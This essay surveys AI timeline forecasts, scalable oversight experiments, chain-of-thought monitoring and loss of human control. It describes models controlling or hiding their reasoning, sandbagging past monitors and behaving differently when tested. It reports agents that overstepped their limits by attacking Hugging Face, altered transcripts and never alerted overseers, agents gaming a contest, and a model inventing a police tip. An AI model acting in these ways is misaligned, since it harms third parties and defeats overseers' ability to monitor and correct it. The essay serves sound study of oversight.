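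Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their view of the speed-up after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculates that the report implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

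Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several extrapolations, which mostly fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods draw on overlapping evidence from one company: METR's estimate, staff reports of their own productivity, and Anthropic's ratings of how much work Claude does. If the low end of METR's estimate, 1.3-fold, is right, AI's contribution is only about 1.24-fold. According to Zvi, that is within the range the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, 1.15 to 1.3. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

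### Track records and motives

Experts have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this was only five of 15 problems. But in spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a Claude model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

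Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. This supports the higher forecasts, although a single event can't refute a forecast of 30%.

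People who expected human-level AI sooner did better on some of these questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group of mostly junior AI professionals, whose median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median date for human-level AI was 2030, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public interest. Their success is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it is weaker evidence for 2030 itself, because a forecaster can predict next year's scores correctly and still be wrong about what score would mean human-level ability.

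Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in early 2025 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, had predicted AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but considers it unlikely to come true.

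Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but a target is weaker evidence than a forecast because a company may set an ambitious date to motivate its staff. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That statement is about the company's present position, so outsiders with access to its data can check it much sooner than the 2028 predictions.

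Forecasters learn to judge probabilities well by making many similar predictions and checking which came true. Nobody has had that practice with automated AI research, because it has never happened. Past technologies are poor substitutes because none could invent its own successor. Benchmark forecasts test only the early part of the argument.

Forecasts about control are harder still to score. In Grace's survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In November 2026, Lifland feared that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". An OpenAI employee quoted by Zvi replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Unless forecasters agree on what counts as losing control, they could disagree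 about whether it has happened even after the forecast date passes.

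## Experiments on whether people can check systems more capable than themselves

Forecasters may disagree about what losing control would mean, but researchers can already test part of it: whether people can check the work of a system more capable than they are. Checking that an answer is right, understanding how the system reached it, and predicting what the system will do next are three different things. A chess player doesn't need to understand AlphaZero's moves to predict that it would win. An investor can follow every step of a business plan that turns out to be wrong. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof as correct although none of them yet understood it.

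### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge and Claude worked on the hypothesis for about six weeks. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and replaced one of its techniques with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge is not yet expert in the parts Claude contributed.

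Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Someone reading one line a minute during normal working hours would need about 140 years, but a computer checked it in a day. Lean passes each proof to a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

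People still had to make sure that the theorem proved in the code was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier with the same name, because Lean cannot check this. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a two-line definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this definition exactly. Dozens of people also compiled the code without errors, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

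Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documented the checks on the proof. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. One independent checker took 28 minutes on a large computer, and another took just over three minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude to run the checks, but the process was not circular because the verdicts came from the checkers, which apply fixed rules and contain no language model.

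In 2026 AI models became good at finding software bugs, and they found several in the proof checkers themselves, including Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. This checker accepted Alpöge's proof too.

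Understanding the proof is taking longer. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that mathematicians normally come to understand a proof as they check it, because they check it by following the argument. He added that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does.

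The shorter version of the proof should make it possible for a person to study the whole argument. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that this version has some 76,000 lines and that the team behind it also found the proof correct. At a line a minute, one person could read it in about eight months, although they could read every line and still miss the main idea.

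### Why most decisions have no equivalent

Computer checking worked for this proof because mathematicians had agreed in advance on an exact definition of success. Each step also either follows from the earlier ones or does not, so a simple program can check millions of steps one at a time without tracking the overall argument. The check works equally well if the author is dishonest or far more intelligent than the reader.

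Few decisions are like this. Suppose an AI system recommends that a hospital close one of its wards. Whether the advice is good depends on how many patients will come next winter, how staff will react and how to weigh longer journeys against lower costs. No axioms settle these questions, and the hospital may not find out for years whether the advice was right. Even if the closure turns out badly, nobody can observe what would have happened if the ward had stayed open.

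Even in software, where formal proof is possible, someone has to say what the program should do. An engineer could prove that a payroll program follows a written tax rule, but if the rule leaves out employees who move abroad mid-year, the program will pay them the wrong amount even though the proof is valid. This is less of a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because people have had more than a century and a half to get its statement right.

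### Weak supervisors and strong students

Where no such checker exists, researchers have looked for ways to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, an approach they call scalable oversight. They usually test these methods on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the judge.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one such test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and Anthropic later gave its automated researchers the same kind of problem. They trained a strong model, GPT-4, on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, including its mistakes. GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model. On language tasks, with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it closed nearly 80% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve when trained on correct answers. But on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer,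 ordinary training on the weaker model's answers closed only about 10% of the gap. That task is closer to real supervision, since it involves judging quality. The experiment also doesn't cover a strong model that conceals information, because GPT-4 had no reason to do so.

In another approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker AI judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

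These are large gains, but the judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting from the story. Software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. A judge who lacks ability has a harder task, because the decisive evidence may be a calculation they cannot follow however clearly someone presents it.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how an overseer's chance of success changes as the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees grows. They had models of different strengths play four games: a debate, a search for a weakness planted in code, a war game, and Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents. They used the results to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap that makes the stronger side a ten-to-one favourite.

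| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 52% |
| Mafia | 14% |
| Finding planted weaknesses in code | 10% |
| War game | 9% |

These rates fall further as the gap widens. The estimates allow for a chain in which each trusted system helps to oversee a slightly stronger one, which makes each gap smaller, but every link can fail. If five links each worked 90% of the time, and failed independently, the chain would work only 59% of the time. The exact percentages come from simple games and older models, so they may not apply to a company's research agents. The general pattern matters more for the question of speed, because human ability stays roughly constant and the gap therefore grows whenever AI improves, unless oversight tools improve as fast.

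Results from 2026 are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate gives a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model's answers than seeing the answer alone or with one adviser arguing for it. This matters for training because a model learns from the judge's rewards even when they are wrong.

But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people who lacked expertise in the subject corrected their mistakes during debates, while weaker AI judges did not. The study kept the debating model the same, varied the judges and recorded what each one believed before the debate, so that a judge who was right from the start would not count as a success for debate. A company with thousands of agents could not have a person judge every debate, and this result suggests that replacing the person with a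 cheap model may remove much of the benefit.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers can also look at how a model arrives at an answer. Reasoning models first write out their working, which researchers call the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training rewards the final answer and doesn't directly reward or punish the working, so the working may contain signs of an intention to misbehave that training has removed from the answer. A second AI system, the monitor, can read all of the working and alert people to anything suspicious.

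People can check a model by reading its working only if the working reflects what produced the answer. To test that, OpenAI changes a task, for example by adding a hint, and asks a monitor to judge from the working alone whether the change affected the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of working, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. Most, but not all, of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at length. On one set of health questions, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its working contained what looked like an independent reason for them.

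OpenAI also measured how well models can control their working when given harmless instructions, such as to write it only in lower-case letters. When the working was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its working described a quiet, sunlit room, and its answer was still correct.

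A model that can write about a sunlit room while answering a history question could in principle write something reassuring while doing something else. Testers had asked for the unrelated writing, so the result shows only that the model can do this when asked. In other tests, where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately perform badly without monitors noticing, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. A monitor designed for the sabotage test, which could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, caught nearly every case. OpenAI's everyday monitoring was less reliable at recognising which cases were urgent.

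So far, OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. If it can't, tasks that require long reasoning should still leave readable traces. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes OpenAI's confidence on this point as unjustified. The range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is also growing. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks Astra can do this way may be about ten times as long as those earlier models could do.

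OpenAI does not know why Astra controls its written reasoning so well. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that the training did not directly reward how the reasoning looked. It is also confident that Astra's new design, a looped transformer, is not responsible. A looped transformer can run the same layers of the network several times before producing the next token, so more of the computation happens between the written words. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

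*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job companies now rely on it for. That is one critic's forecast, but OpenAI also says that if the trend continued, the company would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also write that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

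### Models that recognise a test

Developers predict how a model will behave in use mainly by watching it in tests. The prediction can fail if the model can tell tests from real use, because it might behave well only when it is being tested.

OpenAI tried to make its tests realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Each model continued the task from the same point, while another AI system simulated the tools' responses. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a judge had to pick out the original record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, since a judge that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the simulated version about 50% of the time.

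Astra still wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which it found such a remark from either model, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is encouraging, but OpenAI could remove only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less. The monitor may also have raised fewer flags because it missed more. This is probably less of a problem for serious cases, because destructive actions are usually visible in what a model does, and Astra was easier to monitor by its actions than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

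Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a much larger improvement but was more cautious about it. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

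A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In simulated security exercises run by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it would attack only in a simulation, the result is less worrying. However, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so mistaking a real setting for a simulation could itself be dangerous.

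### Looking inside the network

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could avoid both problems because it doesn't depend on what a model writes or how it behaves when observed. A network is made of neurons, units that each produce a number from the numbers they receive. If researchers knew what those numbers stood for, they might be able to see that a model had recognised a test even when its written reasoning didn't mention one.

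For years, the standard view has been that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so researchers need additional tools to separate the concepts before they can interpret them. Interpretation would be easier if most neurons turned out to represent mainly one concept each.

Even then, knowing each neuron's function would be far from understanding a decision, which depends on a great many neurons acting together. If one neuron responded to contracts and another to deadlines, an overseer still couldn't tell from this whether the model was about to give honest advice about a contract. And if 90% of the neurons in a network of a million had one clear function, 100,000 would still lack one. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read internal activity, but *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that the company does not yet rely on them.

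### Is checking easier than producing?

People may be able to check a system's work without matching its abilities. Almost anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, for example, including people who could never have solved it. AI can also help people check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites studies in which criticism written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the criticism sometimes described flaws that weren't there.

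*Tampered ML* (2026) tested the reply on the kind of work that an automated laboratory would need to check. Each test asked a model to choose the better of two research proposals that were identical except for one serious flaw. The best models available missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favoured proposals that were detailed, open about their procedure and conventional, even when the flaw lay in those features. The paper describes its accuracy figures as optimistic, because real proposals may have several weaknesses and come with no correct version for comparison. Producing and checking are separate skills, and the paper notes that AI systems can be better at either.

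Checking works better when people can turn a judgement into something more like a proof. *FormalJudge* (2026) used four sizes of the same family of models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and had each size judge whether agents of every size had been deceptive. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and letting the judges reason first did not reliably help. In the alternative method, the judge extracted only simple facts from the record, and a logic program worked out what followed from them. With this method, even the smallest judge did far better on the largest agents than the best ordinary judge did. But the method can only use facts that appear in the record, and someone has to decide which combinations of facts would amount to deception.

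A good monitor can also create more work than people can handle. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and 60 involve serious misbehaviour, close to the rate at which OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra in the replayed tasks. A monitor that catches 95% of these will find 57 and miss three. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tasks, people will have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate, and only about one alert in nineteen will be real. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

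Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors, both will miss the same error once in 400 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in 20 if they always miss the same errors. Different people wrote the programs that checked the Riemann proof, using different code, so a bug in one was unlikely to appear in the others. But two language models may have learned from much of the same text, and *Tampered ML* found weaknesses that several leading models shared.

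*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes limiting what an agent may do instead of relying entirely on judging its answers. Its method combines a preference for cautious actions with a statistical way to decide how much caution is needed, and offers formal guarantees while the agent is in use. Under any such method, an overseer who can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one will sometimes have to block both.

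## How people can lose their part in decisions

Checking an AI system's work does little good unless someone can still act on the result. People can lose that ability when machines act before anyone can respond, or when a company drops review to keep up with rivals that have done the same. Reviewers may approve work they can't judge or forget how to do the work themselves. An agent may also do something nobody asked for, but in the other cases the AI can be doing exactly what its owner wants.

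### Too fast to stop by hand

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official account, published that September by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, begins with an investment company that wanted protection against falling prices. It set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's only rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size, which traders carried out partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

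Fast trading programs at other firms bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster even as the price collapsed. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price steadied and recovered. The disorder in individual shares lasted longer. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

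The causes are still in dispute. The exchange's owner argued that the large sale was too small a part of the market to explain the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to it. On any of these accounts, the crucial seconds passed before a person could have understood what was happening. The programs were simple and followed rules that people had chosen. The stop that worked was automatic, and people had designed it beforehand.

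AI agents create a similar problem in slower kinds of work, because there are so many of them. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents took one action a minute, and a person needed ten seconds to check each action, checking them all would take 5,000 people working at once. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), automated monitors check the agents' actions before they go ahead, and people supervise the work more generally.

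The same article describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered how to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents complained about the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. The rest of the contest had collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before the organisers read the complaints.

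The researchers could safely let events run because the system was isolated. The agents that complained were right and used the proper channel, and the organisers could later reconstruct what had happened. All of this would have been enough if the contest had taken a month. A company could let a monitoring program suspend work as soon as a complaint arrives, as the Chicago exchange did with its safeguard, but it would then have to accept interruptions from mistaken complaints.

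### Approving what one cannot judge

Even when there is time for review, the reviewer may add little. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was nearly always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although they could see instruments that contradicted it and knew those instruments were reliable.

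Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
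| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Someone who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same in both columns, if the cases were equally hard. Even the very experienced radiologists, who could have made the assessment alone, were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Someone reviewing suggestions from an AI more capable than any person would have less basis for judging them than these radiologists had.

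Relying on good advice is often sensible, which makes the problem harder to fix. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would therefore have a reason to remove the human reviewer once the AI became the better of the two. But average accuracy is a poor measure of rare and very serious errors, which are the main reason for having a reviewer.

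Within months of starting to use AI, people may also become worse at working without it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

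### Rivals who skip review

Suppose two companies use agents that finish a design in one day. One releases each design at once, while the other has people spend four more days reviewing each design before the agents start the next. In 250 working days, the first company releases 250 designs and the second releases 50. If a tenth of the unreviewed designs are faulty, the first company still has 225 good ones. It wins if faults cost little or customers bear the cost, but loses if a single fault can bankrupt it. How far competition pushes people out of decisions therefore depends on what mistakes cost and who pays for them.

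In AI research, many mistakes do little harm and working faster can bring large rewards. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected that once AI could carry out complete research cycles, people would be the bottleneck and companies "will try to remove the humans". Companies can also keep human review but shorten it, for instance by checking a sample of the work or only the most dangerous changes. To check only the most dangerous changes, however, a company has to know beforehand which ones they are.

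### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what such pressures would do to a whole society. They begin by noting that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people to function, though this is easy to overlook because nobody has seen that need disappear. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and a ruler who needs soldiers has to consider that they may refuse to fire on a crowd.

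Next, AI replaces people in these roles because it is cheaper or better. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and, unless they had other income, have less influence as customers. They would also have less influence over the state. Suppose the share of a government's revenue that comes from people's work and spending falls from 80% to 20% as it taxes AI companies instead. A general strike would then threaten a much smaller part of the budget.

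AI could also make existing problems worse. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, such as online content that holds attention by making readers angry. Software that is better at earning those rewards will cause more harm.

The damage then spreads from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion. Remedies may only move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, they rely on a state that no longer needs them. If it protects people from manipulative AI content by controlling what they see, it could use that control against them.

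Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people live well, perhaps better than now, but decide very little. They compare these people to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have modern tools for making and sharing their art but little influence over the states around them. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

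None of these steps requires a sudden jump in ability or a hostile system. A firm can replace its bookkeepers as soon as software does their job slightly better for the money, and its lawyers several years later. The bookkeeping software does exactly what the firm wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. They also describe a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones, so early prosperity would not prove that the process was harmless.

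The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people's deliberate control would fail once their labour was no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians take great care not to offend them. These cases suggest that votes and established institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. However, in both cases the state still relies on human police officers, officials and soldiers. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI did those jobs, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate. No past society has been in that position, so there is no historical evidence on whether votes alone would be enough.

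### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one show a society sliding towards disaster, with each change reinforcing the next and no serious opposition. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Their expectations also matter as much as the facts. In a bank run, for example, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

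Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that the pressures on different systems reinforce each other, so a government trying to protect jobs would face companies with growing wealth and influence. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth and peaceful decline less likely, but it doesn't make a good outcome likely, because an upheaval could also bring war or a government that uses AI to suppress its opponents. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance would work best early, while strikes are still disruptive and the state still needs its citizens.

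### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In gradual disempowerment, people hand over their part in decisions, but AI agents can also take actions that nobody handed to them, as agents at OpenAI did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and it ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately in an environment cut off from the internet. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other on a message board that one agent had set up. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to get material that would help them pass the test.

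Most of the dates below come from Reuters reporting, carried in two Straits Times articles, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* and *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, and in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. OpenAI said the original Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

| 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
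|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts and appeared to probe the site | OpenAI missed it at the time |
| About 9 July | Agents tried to leave the test environment | OpenAI did not yet realise |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI still did not realise |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had hacked it | The public knew of the attack, but OpenAI had not connected it with its own agents |
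| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff found evidence in their logs | OpenAI |
| About 20 July | The two companies discussed the attack for the first time | Both companies, and the FBI already knew of the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role | Everyone |

OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role in the break-in about five days after it ended, and only after the victim had described it publicly. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training process told Reuters that the company often runs many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. OpenAI has conceded that, looking back, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

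Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the episode for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Axios reports that both their investigation and OpenAI's own found that the agents often recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment. Most carried on anyway, some because other agents were doing so. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. In the simulated conference, agents reported the cheating, but people read the reports too late. At OpenAI, handling complaints faster would not have helped because no agent made one.

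The investigators also had more records than they could read, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The investigators relied heavily on AI to search the records, but it sometimes missed evidence or gave confident wrong answers. People were therefore at a disadvantage both in noticing the attack and in finding out what had happened.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it says that the protections on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but much better evidence that a leading company can fail for days to notice what a large group of its own agents is doing. People did regain control, and OpenAI later paused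 some of its work. The agents had no plan to escape human control permanently, but a group with such a plan might have used those days to pursue it.

A much smaller incident went unnoticed for far longer. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. An automated process had prompted it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying anything, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

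Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about it, then found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam, so no investigator had received it. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the test process and added a check to future tests. Anthropic says that this and similar incidents had minimal effects. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in most of these incidents, Claude had met an obstacle and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

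The police tip seems to have had a simpler cause. Whoever wrote the instructions had listed some harmful things a model might do on a website but had not thought of this one. A clerk with the same instructions would have known not to invent a witness in a murder case. Nobody needed special expertise to see that the tip was wrong, and there was plenty of time, but nobody was looking. The model didn't need great ability to cause the problem either, so a company can lose track of a weak model as well as a strong one.

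### Reasons people may stay in charge

In these cases people missed particular events, which doesn't mean they have lost the power to decide what AI is for. At the leading companies, people still choose research priorities and decide which models to release, and they step in during many of the longer tasks that agents complete. A person who sets the goal and can cancel the project keeps a great deal of control, even without reading every line of code.

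The law also gives companies a reason to keep that control, because they usually can't pass the blame to a machine. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. After the Hugging Face incident, a nonprofit sued OpenAI, which says the case has no merit. But legal responsibility makes someone pay after harm has happened, so it depends on somebody discovering the harm and tracing it to its source. Without Anthropic's report, the Philadelphia police would probably never have known that an AI wrote the tip. Responsibility can also fall on a person who had no real chance to prevent a mistake, such as an employee who must approve a thousand decisions a day.

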